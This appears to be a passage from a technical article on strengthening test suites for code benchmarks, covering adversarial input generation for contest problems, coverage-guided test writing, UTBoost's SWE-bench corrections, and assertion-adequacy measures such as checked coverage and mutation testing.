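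To compare the two datasets, Wang, Liu and colleagues ran each one's tests on past submissions, 1.72 million in all, whose correctness was already known. They counted the problems for which the tests accepted at least 90 per cent of the correct submissions and rejected at least 90 per cent of the wrong ones. The smallest version of CodeContests+ met this standard on over 80 per cent more problems than the original, even though it has about 25 tests per problem and the original has 101.

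### Which inputs to try

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, build their tests with three strategies that experienced problem setters also use.

The first method is to try every small input. A program can run in moments on all 120 lists of one to four numbers in which each number is 1, 2 or 3. Many mistakes in handling boundaries, ties and repeated values appear even in lists this small.

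Other mistakes appear only with large numbers, so the second strategy combines random inputs with extreme ones. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that adds up the squares of the numbers from 1 to *N*, storing the total in a 32-bit integer. The program is right for every *N* up to 1,860, but at 1,861 the total no longer fits, so testing every *N* up to 1,000 would miss the mistake.

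The third strategy is to write inputs that defeat a particular bad algorithm. AutoCode uses it mainly against slow programs, building inputs whose structure forces an algorithm to do the most work. A simple version of quicksort, for instance, is fast on shuffled lists but very slow on sorted ones. The strategy also works against programs that give wrong answers. Suppose the task is to pay a sum with as few coins as possible, and a program always takes the largest coin that fits. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, it pays 6 as 4 + 1 + 1 instead of 3 + 3. Someone who knows this shortcut can write that input directly.

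On 7,538 problems, AutoCode's tests accepted 3.7 per cent of the wrong submissions and rejected 14.1 per cent of the correct ones. The four earlier datasets in the comparison, including CodeContests+, accepted 7.7 to 12.1 per cent of the wrong ones and rejected 25.8 to 46.3 per cent of the correct ones. AutoCode's strategies overlap a good deal. On a separate set of 720 recent problems, the full method accepted 1.3 per cent of wrong programs, and dropping any one strategy raised that only to between 1.4 and 1.7 per cent, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points.

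### Attacking the validator before the submissions

The validators in CodeContests+ rejected some valid tests and accepted some invalid ones. In one problem, the size of a memory block is a power of two and the exponent can be 0, but the validator required an exponent of at least 1, so it rejected every test with a block of size 1. Another problem allows at most 100,000 pairs of friends, but its validator accepted almost two million. A correct program designed for 100,000 pairs could run out of time on such an input and fail.

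Shi and colleagues therefore have CodeHacker attack its own tools first. A language model proposes an illegal input that the validator might accept and a legal one that it might reject. If either attack works, the model rewrites the validator using those cases, and the attacks repeat. The loop ends after a set number of consecutive failed attacks.

CodeHacker puts the checker through the same process, using wrong outputs that look right and right outputs that look unusual. An added risk is that the model may misjudge which outputs are right and so introduce an error into the checker. To limit this risk, CodeHacker uses only very small inputs, has the model work out each answer step by step, and has a second model review the reasoning. Human experts still had to write or repair the tools in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, mostly for difficult problems.

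CodeHacker then attacks individual submissions. It reads the code, runs it on small inputs to check for suspected bugs, and uses Python to calculate whether a number will overflow or a loop will take too long. Then it writes a program that generates the attacking input. An attack succeeds only if the validator accepts the input, the reference solution handles it, and the submission fails.

One program that CodeHacker targeted had to write a number *N* as the sum of four different positive integers, at least three of which are products of two different primes. For any *N* above 30, the program printed 6, 10, 14 and *N* − 30. This fails only when *N* − 30 is 6, 10 or 14, and CodeHacker found all three failing inputs (36, 40 and 44). Random large inputs would almost never have included them.

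Reasoning helps a model find inputs that break wrong programs. DeepSeek V3.2 was tested on submissions that had passed a dataset's tests but failed the official ones, so each was known to have a fault. It broke 64.8 per cent of them with its reasoning mode on, but only 23.8 per cent with it off.

Shi and colleagues added the successful inputs to the tests for 2,000 CodeContests+ problems. The share of wrong submissions that the tests rejected rose from about 85 to 96 per cent. The gain may be smaller for new wrong programs, since CodeHacker generated the inputs to break submissions from the same dataset. The models' scores changed much less than they had on HumanEval+. DeepSeek V3.2's score, for example, fell from 83.3 to 81.6 per cent.

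On problems with several right answers, repairing the validators lowered the share of wrong programs that the tests rejected from 82.18 to 82.08 per cent. Some wrong programs had been failing only on illegal inputs, which had made the old tests look a little stronger than they were.

The new tests also rejected about 0.2 percentage points more of the submissions labelled correct. Shi and colleagues attribute this to hidden bugs in those submissions. They may be right, but a few faulty new tests would have the same effect. To tell which explanation is correct, someone would have to check whether each rejected submission is actually wrong.

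### Inputs written by contestants

People were looking for inputs that break each other's programs long before language models did. During a Codeforces contest, once a rival's program has passed the initial tests, a participant can "hack" it by submitting an input that breaks it. The participant gains points for a successful hack and loses points for a failed one.

*Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) collects 288,617 successful hacks for 5,578 problems. Of the roughly one million attempts it records, 15.4 per cent used an input that broke the problem's rules, despite the penalty.

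The collection is missing many of the large inputs that tests most need. Codeforces shortens long inputs in the data it provides, so Hort and Moonen had to leave out another 104,765 successful hacks, which probably include many that work because of their size. They could match only 2,196 of the broken programs to their source code, which limits how far others can use the collection to study why an input breaks a program.

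### An audit of AtCoder's official tests

All these datasets treat the contest platform's verdict as correct, though it can be wrong. Hort and Moonen cite an earlier study of AtCoder, a Japanese contest platform, in which random inputs showed that the platform had accepted wrong programs for 43.1 per cent of 939 problems.

Xie, Xie and colleagues published a more careful audit, *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, in August 2026. They took 106 medium-difficulty AtCoder problems and, for each, up to 200 C++ programs that AtCoder had accepted, 20,375 programs in total. They then gave the problems to five coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.4, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two agents running on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

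Each agent saw only the problem statement and one accepted solution, not the official tests or the programs under audit. Unlike CodeHacker, it therefore had to write one set of inputs that would work against any wrong program, which also saves the work of attacking submissions one by one. The agents could submit up to 50 inputs per problem.

When a program crashed on one of these inputs or gave an unexpected output, the researchers had to establish that the program was at fault. They used three checks:

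- **Agreement.** Eight accepted human solutions ran on the same input, and the output that most of them agreed on became the expected one. The solution that the agent had seen was one of the eight, but it could not form a majority alone.
- **Brute force.** If a larger group of accepted programs disagreed with the eight, or the expected output was otherwise in doubt, a brute-force program could settle the matter. Such a program tries every possibility. It is far too slow for a contest, but simple enough to trust.
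- **Legality.** A validator had to accept the input. A model wrote the validator from the problem statement alone, without seeing the inputs it would judge. Before use, it had to accept every official test input and reject an empty one.

Codex's inputs produced 729 repeatable failures among the accepted programs. The researchers withdrew 125 after comparing the outputs with those of additional accepted programs, and another 15 where the outputs differed only by rounding. That left 589 wrong programs, or 2.9 per cent of the sample, spread across 74 of the 106 problems. Of these programs, 545 gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed.

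Of the 125 withdrawn cases, 123 came from a single problem, where the eight independently written reference solutions disagreed with most of the 200 accepted programs. If the researchers had relied on those eight alone, they would have wrongly marked 123 programs as incorrect. For the 589 confirmed cases, even three reference solutions gave the same results.

As a further check, they had a model write new solutions for the affected problems without showing it the expected outputs. The new solutions produced the expected output in every wrong-answer case. A separate review traced the cause of each of the 44 crashes.

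Some of the inputs that AtCoder's tests missed are tiny. One accepted program is supposed to find the length of the longest substring that occurs twice in a string without overlapping. For the string `aa`, the answer is 1, but the program prints 0.

The five agents together exposed 906 wrong programs, or 4.4 per cent of the sample. No single agent found more than 597, so a second agent adds a good deal even when the first is strong. One of the researchers reviewed 203 of the 906 cases and overturned none. The sample contains only the first accepted programs for each problem, so percentages from it are not estimates for AtCoder as a whole.

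The validators cut the combined count by more than half, to 906. The researchers dropped another 1,094 programs that had failed only on illegal inputs, which is not valid evidence that a program is wrong. Some of these may well be wrong, but nobody looked for legal inputs that would break them, so 906 is a minimum.

### How the agents compare with official and random tests

The researchers also ran the agents' inputs on 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected. They ignored failures caused only by running out of time.

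| Tests | Known wrong programs caught |
|---|---|
| AtCoder's official tests | 93.6% |
| The five agents, each on its own | 91.9–93.2% |
| Random inputs, same limit of 50 | 82.7% |

The official tests fall short of 100 per cent mainly because they catch many of the remaining programs by timeout, which doesn't count here. They also caught 1,136 wrong programs that Codex's inputs missed. That number isn't comparable with the 589 that Codex found and AtCoder missed, because the 1,136 are programs that AtCoder had rejected and the 589 are programs it had accepted. But both numbers are large enough to justify keeping the official tests, where they are available, and adding the agents' inputs.

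The AtCoder problems are years old, so the agents might have remembered discussions of them from training. Xie and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 41 Codeforces problems from March to June 2026, after the training cutoff of the model they used, Claude Opus 4.8. They collected 63 wrong AI-written programs that passed the sample tests in the problem statements, and compared several ways to generate inputs. The table shows the average share of these programs that 1, 20 or 50 randomly chosen inputs caught.

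| Method | 1 input | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 22% | 85% | 95% |
| CodeContests+ | 21% | 73% | 81% |
| EvalPlus-style mutation | 12% | 63% | 71% |
| CodeContests mutation | 8% | 40% | 51% |
| Random | 18% | 38% | 45% |

A single random input did nearly as well as one from the agent, but further random inputs added little because they tended to catch the same programs. The agent's inputs were more varied and kept exposing new failures.

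The percentages are too high for every method, because a program entered the set of 63 only if at least one method had caught it. EvalPlus was at a disadvantage because it was built for Python values with known types. Contest inputs are plain text, so the researchers had to guess the types. The agent's lead over CodeContests+ is statistically clear at 50 inputs but not at 20. The agent also had more chances to revise its work, because the comparison gave each method the same number of inputs but not the same amount of computation.

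For these newer problems, the expected outputs came from three accepted human solutions. To check them, the researchers ran AI-written programs that had passed the sample tests on 1,795 of the agent's inputs and compared the most common answer with the expected one. The two differed for 15 inputs, and the researchers accepted the human solutions' answer each time. Brute force confirmed that answer for 13 of the inputs, all from one problem, but the other two inputs were too large to check this way. Models can make the same mistake, so agreement among AI-written programs is weaker evidence than the number of programs suggests.

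## Testing branches that the original tests never run

A contest program reads one input and prints one answer, so a tool can easily try thousands of inputs. A test in a repository may need a database, a settings file and several objects before it can call the changed function, so trying thousands of set-ups without guidance is rarely practical. A coverage tool narrows the search by showing which code no test has run yet.

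### Coverage of the refund function

Line coverage is the share of executable lines that the tests run. For branch coverage, each `if` or `elif` counts as two outcomes, true and false. The body of the reference `refund` function has eight executable lines, not counting the bare `else:`. It has three decisions, which make six outcomes.

| Tests | Lines run | Branch outcomes taken |
|---|---|---|
| day 10 (the original) | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
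| days 10 and 61 | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| days 10, 45 and 61 | 8 of 8 (100%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |

The test for day 61 makes all three conditions false, so it adds three outcomes to the coverage. If it also checks that the payment is 0, it catches patch C, which keeps paying half after day 60. A test for day 90 would raise coverage by the same amount, but it would miss a patch that pays half for just one day too long, which the day 61 test would catch.

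Branch coverage is stricter than line coverage where an `if` has no `else`. The last three lines of the function add an entry to the ledger if `paid` is above zero and then return `paid`. The original test runs all three, but the condition is never false. A patch that dropped the condition and recorded every request would also pass that test. Branch coverage can help a tester find the untested case, but the tester still has to decide what to assert, because the issue doesn't specify whether a refund of zero belongs in the ledger.

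### Which lines matter to a patch

Coverage of a whole repository is almost useless for judging how well the tests cover a patch. Suppose a project has 100,000 lines, its tests run 90,000 of them, and a patch adds ten more. Coverage rounds to 90.0 per cent whether the tests run all ten new lines or none.

Measuring only the changed lines is too narrow, because a change can cause an error a few lines later. Program slicing finds the lines connected to a change. A backward slice contains the lines that set a value the changed code uses or decide whether it runs. A forward slice contains the lines that the changed code affects in either of these ways.

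Suppose the refund function already existed and paid a quarter of the price after day 30, and the reference patch changed only the line `paid = amount / 2`. The backward slice adds the two comparisons of `days`, which decide whether that line runs. The forward slice adds the check on `paid`, the ledger entry and the return. That makes six relevant lines, and a test for day 45 runs them all. The lines that set the full refund and the zero refund are outside the slice.

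In SWE-ABS, Yu, Cao and colleagues follow these dependencies for up to five steps in each direction and combine the two slices. If *L* is the set of relevant lines and *E* the set of lines that the tests run, their coverage measure is

coverage = |*E* ∩ *L*| / |*L*|

Each slice stays within the function or class that the patch changed, because analysing a whole program would take too much computation. This leaves out every effect that crosses a function boundary. For example, a change to the ledger's format could break a monthly report elsewhere in the shop's code that adds up the ledger, but the slice would include none of the report's code.

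The tool has two smaller gaps. It ignores changes to imports and to simple assignments outside any function, so a fix that only changed a constant such as `FULL_REFUND_DAYS = 30` would apparently leave it nothing to cover. The slice also starts from the reference patch, so it can miss other lines that a wrong patch may change. In the example above, if a solver corrected the half refund but broke the zero refund, the mistake would fall outside the slice, and only an older test could catch it.

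### Writing a test that reaches the code

The most direct method is to show a language model which code the tests miss. *LLM-Guided Issue Generation from Uncovered Code Segments* (2026) describes CoverUp, a tool for Python that measures the existing tests' coverage, finds functions with unrun lines or branches, and gives the model short excerpts with the gaps marked. The model can request more context. SWE-ABS similarly gives the model a list of the missed lines, and the model revises its tests and reruns them on the reference patch.

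A loop that adds tests to raise branch coverage needs a stopping rule, since some branches may be impossible to reach. The loop in *SpecForge* (2026) ends when coverage reaches a target or when several rounds in a row each gain less than a set minimum. If that minimum were 5 percentage points, for example, at most 20 rounds could meet it, because coverage cannot exceed 100 per cent.

A model may also misjudge how to reach a line. The system in *Refining LLM-based Directed Test Input Generation via Runtime Value Feedback* (2026) gives the model one target line and the code of the functions that lead to it. It runs the input the model proposes, checks whether the program reached the line, and tells the model what values the variables had during the run. If the target were the half refund and the model tried day 20, the feedback would show `days` as 20 at the first comparison, and the model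 could try a later day.

Coverage feedback has to be detailed enough for the model to act on. *NEUROTESTGEN* (2026) reports that a method can count as fully covered even when some of its branches have only partly run, for instance where an `if` combines several conditions. Its model was then not told which combinations were left to test, and coverage stopped improving.

Older tools don't use a language model. EvoSuite, which writes tests for Java, starts with a set of tests and repeatedly changes them by inserting, removing or replacing statements, or by joining parts of two tests. A score that estimates how close each test comes to its goal guides the search (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*). For the half refund, day 25 would score better than day 10 because it is nearer to 31. A setting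 that is either on or off has no intermediate values, so the score can't guide the search towards the right one. CodaMosa combines the two approaches by asking a language model for tests of functions the tests barely cover when the search stalls, then adding those tests to the search.

Symbolic execution calculates an input instead of searching for one. It treats `days` as an unknown and collects the conditions along a path, here `days > 30` and `days <= 60`. A solver then returns a value that meets both, such as 31. This is exact, but the number of paths can double with every decision, so ten independent `if` statements in a row make 1,024 paths. The solver also needs a description of any outside library or database the path uses.

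### Why a repository is harder

A test of `refund` needs two numbers and an empty ledger. In a real shop's code, the ledger would be a database table, and the function might need a customer, an order and the shop's settings. A test must import the right helpers, create all of these in the right order, and clean up afterwards, because a leftover ledger entry could make the next test's count wrong.

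Reaching a new branch sometimes requires changing something other than the function's arguments. *PILOT* (2025) generates tests for command-line programs and reaches new branches by changing the command's options, the contents of input files or the environment. One of its test scripts has to create and encode a tiny raw video before it can run the program under test.

*Benchmarking LLMs for Unit Test Generation from Real-World Functions* (2025) compares the difficulty of testing functions from real projects with that of testing TestEval, an older collection of solutions to programming puzzles. Five tests by CodeLlama-7B, a small model from 2023, covered 71 per cent of the branches on TestEval and 22 per cent on the real functions. Current models would do far better on both.

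### UTBoost

Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, tackled a question that doesn't come up for a single function: where in the repository does a new test belong? Their tool does not measure coverage. It has a language model, GPT-4o, narrow down the location in three steps, each time with the issue and the original tests to hand:

1. The model sees the repository's files as a tree and names the three most likely to need new tests.
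2. It sees those files with only the headers of their classes and functions, and picks the relevant ones.
3. It sees the full code of those parts and picks the lines where a test should go.

The model then receives the chosen lines, with ten more on each side, and writes new tests and the imports they need. It does this 61 times per task, mostly at settings that make its output more varied. The most varied settings exposed weak tests that the other settings had missed.

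UTBoost checks the new tests by differential testing, running them on the reference patch and on agents' patches that passed the original tests. If the results differ, two of the researchers examine the patches and tests and have to agree that the original tests were inadequate.

One task from the plotting library seaborn was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The original test had missing values in both `x` and `y`. An agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the original test but failed a new one in which only `x` had a missing value. The patch may also do something worse, which is to match up the wrong values without raising an error when `x` and `y` each have one missing value in different rows, because the shortened lists then have equal lengths.

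The original test never ran the line that raises the error, which is in the agent's patch. Measuring coverage on that patch would have flagged the line. Coverage of the reference patch shows which necessary branches the tests skip, but an agent's patch can also contain unwanted branches, so coverage is worth measuring on both.

UTBoost found 36 tasks with insufficient tests when applied to patches from the public leaderboards of December 2024. Of these, 23 are in SWE-bench Lite and 26 in SWE-bench Verified, with 13 in both.

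| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with insufficient tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| Patches that had passed those tasks | 599 | 584 |
| Rejected by the new tests | 170 (28.4%) | 92 (15.7%) |

The percentages apply only to tasks already known to have weak tests, not to the whole benchmark. UTBoost also needs at least one passing patch to compare with the reference, so it excluded about a quarter of the tasks in Lite and a fifth of those in Verified.

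UTBoost's tests have proved less useful against newer agents. When Yu, Cao and colleagues evaluated them on 11,041 passing patches from 30 later agents, the tests rejected 105, or about 1 per cent, and affected only 10 of the 500 Verified tasks. UTBoost confirmed weak tests using mistakes that agents made in 2024, and later agents may make different ones. The remaining tests were also unsound, since SWE-ABS rejected about twenty times as many of the same patches.

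### Errors in reading the test logs

The UTBoost paper's best-known figure, 345 wrongly accepted patches, reflects errors in reading test logs as well as weak tests. SWE-bench runs the tests and then uses a short program, called a parser, to read each test's name and result from the log. The parser misread entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it read the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name.

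The same parser had supplied the lists of tests that a patch must pass, so a test that it misread could be missing from the list, and a patch could fail that test without penalty. Yu, Zhu and colleagues wrote a better parser, which changed the lists for 164 tasks in Lite and 271 in Verified, more than half of each. Most of these corrections changed no verdicts, but they showed that 64 patches in Lite and 79 in Verified had wrongly passed.

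Some patches failed for both reasons. Together, the new tests and the new parser caught 176 failing patches in Lite and 169 in Verified, or 345 in total. The new tests caught 262 of these, and only the parser caught the other 83. Nearly all of those 83 were in Verified, where the parser mattered almost as much as the tests.

The combined corrections changed 18 of 44 ranks on Lite and 11 of 45 on Verified, although scores changed little. Amazon's agent, which had ranked first on Verified, fell from 55.0 to 53.6 per cent and tied with devlo, which fell from 54.2.

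### Does coverage predict which faults tests catch?

Coverage is a useful target only if tests with higher coverage catch more faults. Two studies at the same conference in 2014 came to opposite conclusions about whether they do.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, suspected that earlier studies had confused the effect of coverage with the effect of suite size. A suite of 3,000 tests runs more code and catches more faults than a suite of three, so coverage and fault detection rise together even if coverage contributes nothing. To separate the two effects, they drew random subsets of the developers' tests for five large Java programs, with 1,000 subsets of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on) and 31,000 in total. They measured each subset's coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

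Inozemtseva and Holmes measured correlation with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if suites with more coverage always kill more mutants and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. With suites of all sizes mixed together, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95. Among suites of equal size, it was usually moderate. It was lower still when they counted only mutants in code that the suite had run, which measures how thoroughly the tests check the code they reach. For the date library Joda Time, τ fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. They concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but should not be a target.

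*Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (Gopinath et al., 2014) compared full test suites across 250 Java projects, rather than subsets of suites. It used each project's own tests and a separate suite generated by a tool. Line coverage was the best predictor of the share of mutants killed, ahead of branch coverage, and adding the number of tests to the model did not improve the prediction.

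The first study is closer to the situation of someone choosing between two suites of ten tests for the same program. The second is closer to that of a developer who wants to know whether a project is badly tested and who has only one suite, with no random subsets.

Chen and colleagues, whose team included Gopinath and Holmes, later argued that comparing random suites of a fixed size is misleading. Size and coverage are so closely linked that holding one constant removes much of the variation in the other, which weakens the correlation whatever the true effect. Developers also don't build suites by picking tests at random until they reach a set number. Chen and colleagues also showed that correlations with a yes-or-no result, such as whether a suite finds one particular bug, have a maximum well below 1. This last objection barely applies to the study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, which measured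 the share of many mutants that each suite detected, but the first two do apply.

Chen and colleagues tried a more realistic comparison on 231 real bugs. They went through the developers' tests in random order and kept a test only if it raised coverage. These suites found more bugs than random suites of the same size. Until coverage was complete, they also did at least as well as suites of the same size chosen to kill mutants. After that, coverage could no longer be used to choose further tests, but mutants still could. The best results came from using coverage first and mutants afterwards.

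The 2014 result has another limitation for benchmarks. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that any mutant the full suite missed was harmless, so their study left out faults in code that no test runs, which coverage is good at exposing. In Apache POI, a library for Microsoft Office files, the developers' tests ran only 67 per cent of the lines, and they excluded 35 per cent of the mutants on this assumption. The study's suites also rarely reached very high coverage, whereas tests can often cover all of a patch's few relevant lines.

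### Coverage of tests that models write

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, asked the same question about tests written by 11 language models. They used about 100,000 tests and 318 Java methods with real bugs, and counted a bug as found if a test passed on the fixed code and failed on the buggy code.

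When the models saw the fixed code, those with higher average branch coverage also found more bugs. The Pearson correlation was 0.86, and it stayed at 0.86 when every suite was cut to ten tests. But it comes from 13 data points, and a better model probably also chooses better inputs and writes better assertions, so higher coverage may be more a sign of good tests than the reason they find bugs. Within a single model's output, the correlation was typically below 0.2. But that comparison mixes tests of different methods, so it can't show whether covering one more branch of the same method would help.

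When the models were given the buggy code, coverage predicted little in any comparison. One buggy method treated the text "abc" as different from the same text in another Java type. A model given this code wrote a test asserting that the two were different, so the test ran the faulty line and passed. Benchmark builders usually show the model the reference patch instead, which avoids this problem as long as the patch is correct.

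### What full coverage establishes

A test that calls `refund` with days 10, 45 and 61 has full line and branch coverage even if it checks nothing, in which case all four patches pass. If it checks the three payments, only patch C fails. Full coverage of the reference patch shows only that every part of the developers' fix has run at least once. The tests may still have missed the inputs on which a wrong patch would differ, or not checked the results. In SWE-ABS, adding tests for uncovered lines raised the number of strengthened tasks only from 190 to 198. Yu, Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that running the code is not enough to expose subtle bugs when the assertions check too little.

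Coverage also can't detect missing code. If the developers forgot part of the issue, their patch has no code for it, and the tests can run every line of the patch without checking that requirement. Tambon, Chenouard and Konstantinou (2026) propose in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* to measure how much of the written request the tests address. They use a language model's attention, the internal weights that link one piece of text to another. Tests guided by this measure found over 30 per cent more faults than tests guided by code coverage. For SWE-bench, the gain would depend on how much of the requirement the issue states.

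## Adding the assertions that tests leave out

Patch B pays the right refunds but never writes to the ledger. It passes the tests that check the payments on days 10, 45 and 61, despite their full coverage, because none of them checks the ledger. Testing more days would not help, so the tests need an assertion that checks the ledger.

### Finding code that no assertion depends on

Checked coverage counts a line only if it contributes to a value that an assertion checks. In *Checked coverage*, Schuler and Zeller (2013) compute it by recording a run of the tests and working backwards from each assertion. This gives a backward slice like the one SWE-ABS takes from a patch, but limited to what happened in that run.

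For the three payment tests, the slices contain the two comparisons of `days`, the three lines that set `paid`, and the return. No assertion depends on the condition `paid > 0` or on the line that writes to the ledger, which patch B omits. Checked coverage is therefore 6 of 8 lines, or 75 per cent.

Schuler and Zeller found a more extreme case in Jaxen, a Java library for searching XML documents. One test, meant to check that a list of search patterns contained no syntax errors, ran 83 per cent of the statements in a parser. Its checked coverage was zero because it never looked at what the parser returned. Adding an assertion that the result was not null raised checked coverage to 65 per cent, because the measure counts the lines an assertion depends on, however weak the assertion is. A parser that returned the same useless object for every pattern would still pass the test.

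An older measure, state coverage, counts results instead of lines. *Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (Hossain and Dwyer, 2022) describes it as the share of a program's outputs and side effects that assertions check. `refund` has one output, the return value, and one side effect, on the ledger. The payment tests check one of the two.

A cruder technique is to delete code and see whether any test fails. Researchers call a method (a function that belongs to a class) pseudo-tested if the tests run it but still pass after a tool has emptied its body. If the method returns a value, the tool makes it return a few fixed values instead, such as 0 and 1. `refund` is not pseudo-tested, because no fixed value satisfies all three payment tests. But if the ledger code were in a helper function, the tests would still pass with that helper emptied, which has the same effect as patch B. Deleting one statement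 at a time, along with anything nested inside it, finds the gap even if the ledger code is not in a helper. The tests still pass after two of the eight possible deletions, those of the condition `paid > 0` and the ledger entry.

Checking tests by deleting code takes few test runs. *Descartes* (2018), which presents a tool for finding pseudo-tested methods, gives an example in which two altered versions of a method showed that the tests did not properly check its result. An ordinary mutation tool made 45 altered versions of the same method.

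Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, found 2,540 such methods among 28,808 in 21 Java projects, or 9 per cent. Every project had some. The causes varied:

- In Commons Codec, a test called a comparison function on several pairs of words and checked none of the results. When the researchers added the assertion, the first pair of words turned out to be wrong.
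- In Commons IO, one class copies everything it receives to two streams. The test checked that both streams held the same data, which is also true if both are empty.
- In Amazon's AWS toolkit for Java, the assertion was inside a function that the tested method was supposed to call. With the method emptied, the assertion never ran.

Developers from three of the projects reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods and considered only 30 worth writing better tests for. A benchmark can shorten such a list by keeping only the methods that the reference patch changes.

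### Counting the mutants that survive

A third way to find gaps is to compare coverage with the share of mutants that the tests kill. The table shows ten mutants of the reference patch. The last column shows the results after adding an assertion that the ledger holds one entry after `refund(100, 10)`.

| Change to the reference patch | Payments checked | Ledger count added |
|---|---|---|
| `<=` becomes `<` in either comparison of `days` (2 mutants) | survive | survive |
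| `<=` becomes `>` in either comparison of `days` (2) | killed | killed |
| `amount / 2` becomes `amount * 2`, `paid = 0` becomes `paid = 1`, or `return paid` becomes `return 0` (3) | killed | killed |
| the ledger line disappears, or `paid > 0` becomes `paid <= 0` (2) | survive | killed |
| `paid > 0` becomes `paid >= 0` (1) | survives | survives |

The measures for the two sets of tests are:

| Measure | Payments checked | Ledger count added |
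|---|---|---|
| Line and branch coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Checked coverage | 75% | 100% |
| Statements that can be deleted unnoticed | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Mutants killed | 50% | 70% |
| Coverage minus mutants killed | 50 points | 30 points |

Checked coverage reaches 100 per cent even though a patch could write the wrong amount in the ledger and still pass the tests. Mutation testing is stricter, but each surviving mutant has to be explained separately. To catch two of the three remaining mutants, the tests need new inputs, days 30 and 60. The last mutant adds a ledger entry for a refund of zero, and no test should reject it because the issue does not specify how to handle that case.

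*Where Tests Fall Short* (Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn, 2026) compared these methods on 30 Java classes. The tests killed a median of 32 per cent of mutants in the code that statement deletion flagged, against 76 per cent in the code that checked coverage flagged, so much of the code flagged by checked coverage was already fairly well tested. Deletion was also faster, taking a median of 20 seconds per class against 273 for checked coverage. It is therefore the better method to try first.

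Checked coverage flags so much well-tested code partly because a slice cannot trace back through a statement that did not run. Suppose the shop decided that a refund of zero should leave no entry, and a test checked that the ledger was empty after day 61. No line wrote to the ledger in that run, so tracing back from the empty ledger would not reach the condition `paid > 0`, which kept it empty.

*Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) describes a tool that reverses each branch outcome the tests cover and observes whether a test fails, instead of using slicing. In six projects where the two methods could be compared, the tests caught 4,763 reversals of outcomes that slicing had not counted as checked. They missed 482 reversals of outcomes that slicing had counted as checked, or 19 per cent of all such outcomes. Some of the disagreement comes from the limits of the slicing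 tool.

### Expected results from the reference patch or the issue

All these methods show where an assertion is missing, but not what it should require. The quickest way to fill it in is to run the reference patch and copy the result into the assertion. But this also copies the reference patch's bugs and incidental choices, such as the ledger format that patch D does not share.

Wu and colleagues describe a study that tested 638 patches for Java bugs with random inputs, taking the expected results from the developers' fixes. The tests flagged 274 of the 381 patches labelled wrong and 16 of the 257 labelled correct. On inspection, ten of those 16 were wrong and six were false alarms. The false alarms came partly from inputs that the program did not have to handle, and partly from flaws or optimisations in the developers' fixes.

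Results recorded from the program before the fix are useful only for testing behaviour that should stay the same, because an assertion copied from buggy code may require the behaviour that the patch has to change. Wu and colleagues cite a repair system that added tests of this kind. Its patches broke less existing behaviour in 16 of 19 relevant cases. Where the original patches had fixed only part of a bug, the extra tests improved two cases and made two worse.

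An assertion can come from the issue instead. The shop asked for a record of each refund, which justifies a test that the ledger gains an entry when a customer is refunded. But according to Wu and colleagues, an inspection of SWE-bench Lite found that 10 per cent of its 300 issues left out necessary information, such as a required name or the exact wording of a message. For those tasks, the assertion cannot be written from the issue alone, and one copied from the reference patch would require something the solver had no way to know.

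A language model can draft assertions from an issue, but it may misread the text. If the same model also writes the patch, it may make the same mistake in both.

### Properties and relations between runs

A tester may know a rule that the output must obey without knowing the exact output. Property-based testing checks such a rule on many generated inputs. Metamorphic testing instead checks a relation between two or more runs of the program. Here is one of each for `refund`, for amounts above zero:

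```python
# Property: a refund above zero adds one ledger entry.
def check_ledger(amount, days):
    before = len(ledger)
    paid = refund(amount, days)
    if paid > 0:
        assert len(ledger) == before + 1

# Metamorphic relation: waiting a day never raises the refund.
def check_waiting(amount, days):
    assert refund(amount, days + 1) <= refund(amount, days)
```

Patch B fails the property on every day through 60. Patch D passes, whatever format it uses for its entries. The property does not specify how to handle refunds of zero. The relation would catch a patch that swapped the full and half refunds, because the payment would rise between day 30 and day 31. It would miss patch A, which ends the full refund a day early but never raises a payment.

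A function that always returns 0 and records nothing would satisfy both checks, just as the Commons IO test passed when both streams were empty. So a few tests with exact answers are worth keeping. A tester could write the whole refund policy as a property, but that would amount to writing a second `refund` function, which could have its own mistakes.

Properties are most useful when the exact output is hard to state or does not matter. One wrong patch in the study by Wang, Pradel and Liu encoded Django's session data in a way that the existing decoder could not read. A test that encodes data, decodes it and compares the result with the original would catch this error without specifying the exact encoded text.

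### Crashes and memory errors

Some behaviour is wrong whatever the program is supposed to return. A crash usually is, and so is a memory error, such as a C program reading memory that it has already released. Yang, Zhikhartsev and colleagues (2017), in *Better Test Cases for Better Automated Program Repair*, built a tool called Opad that uses these signs to reject wrong patches:

1. A fuzzer, a program that makes random changes to existing test inputs, generates new ones and keeps those that take a new path through the code.
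2. Opad runs the old program and the patched program on these inputs and watches for crashes. It also looks for memory errors and leaks, both on the new inputs and on the developers' tests.
3. It rejects the patch if the patched program crashes where the old one did not, or has more memory errors or larger leaks.

Opad makes this comparison because the old program may contain other bugs that the patch was not meant to fix, and the patch should not fail for leaving them in.

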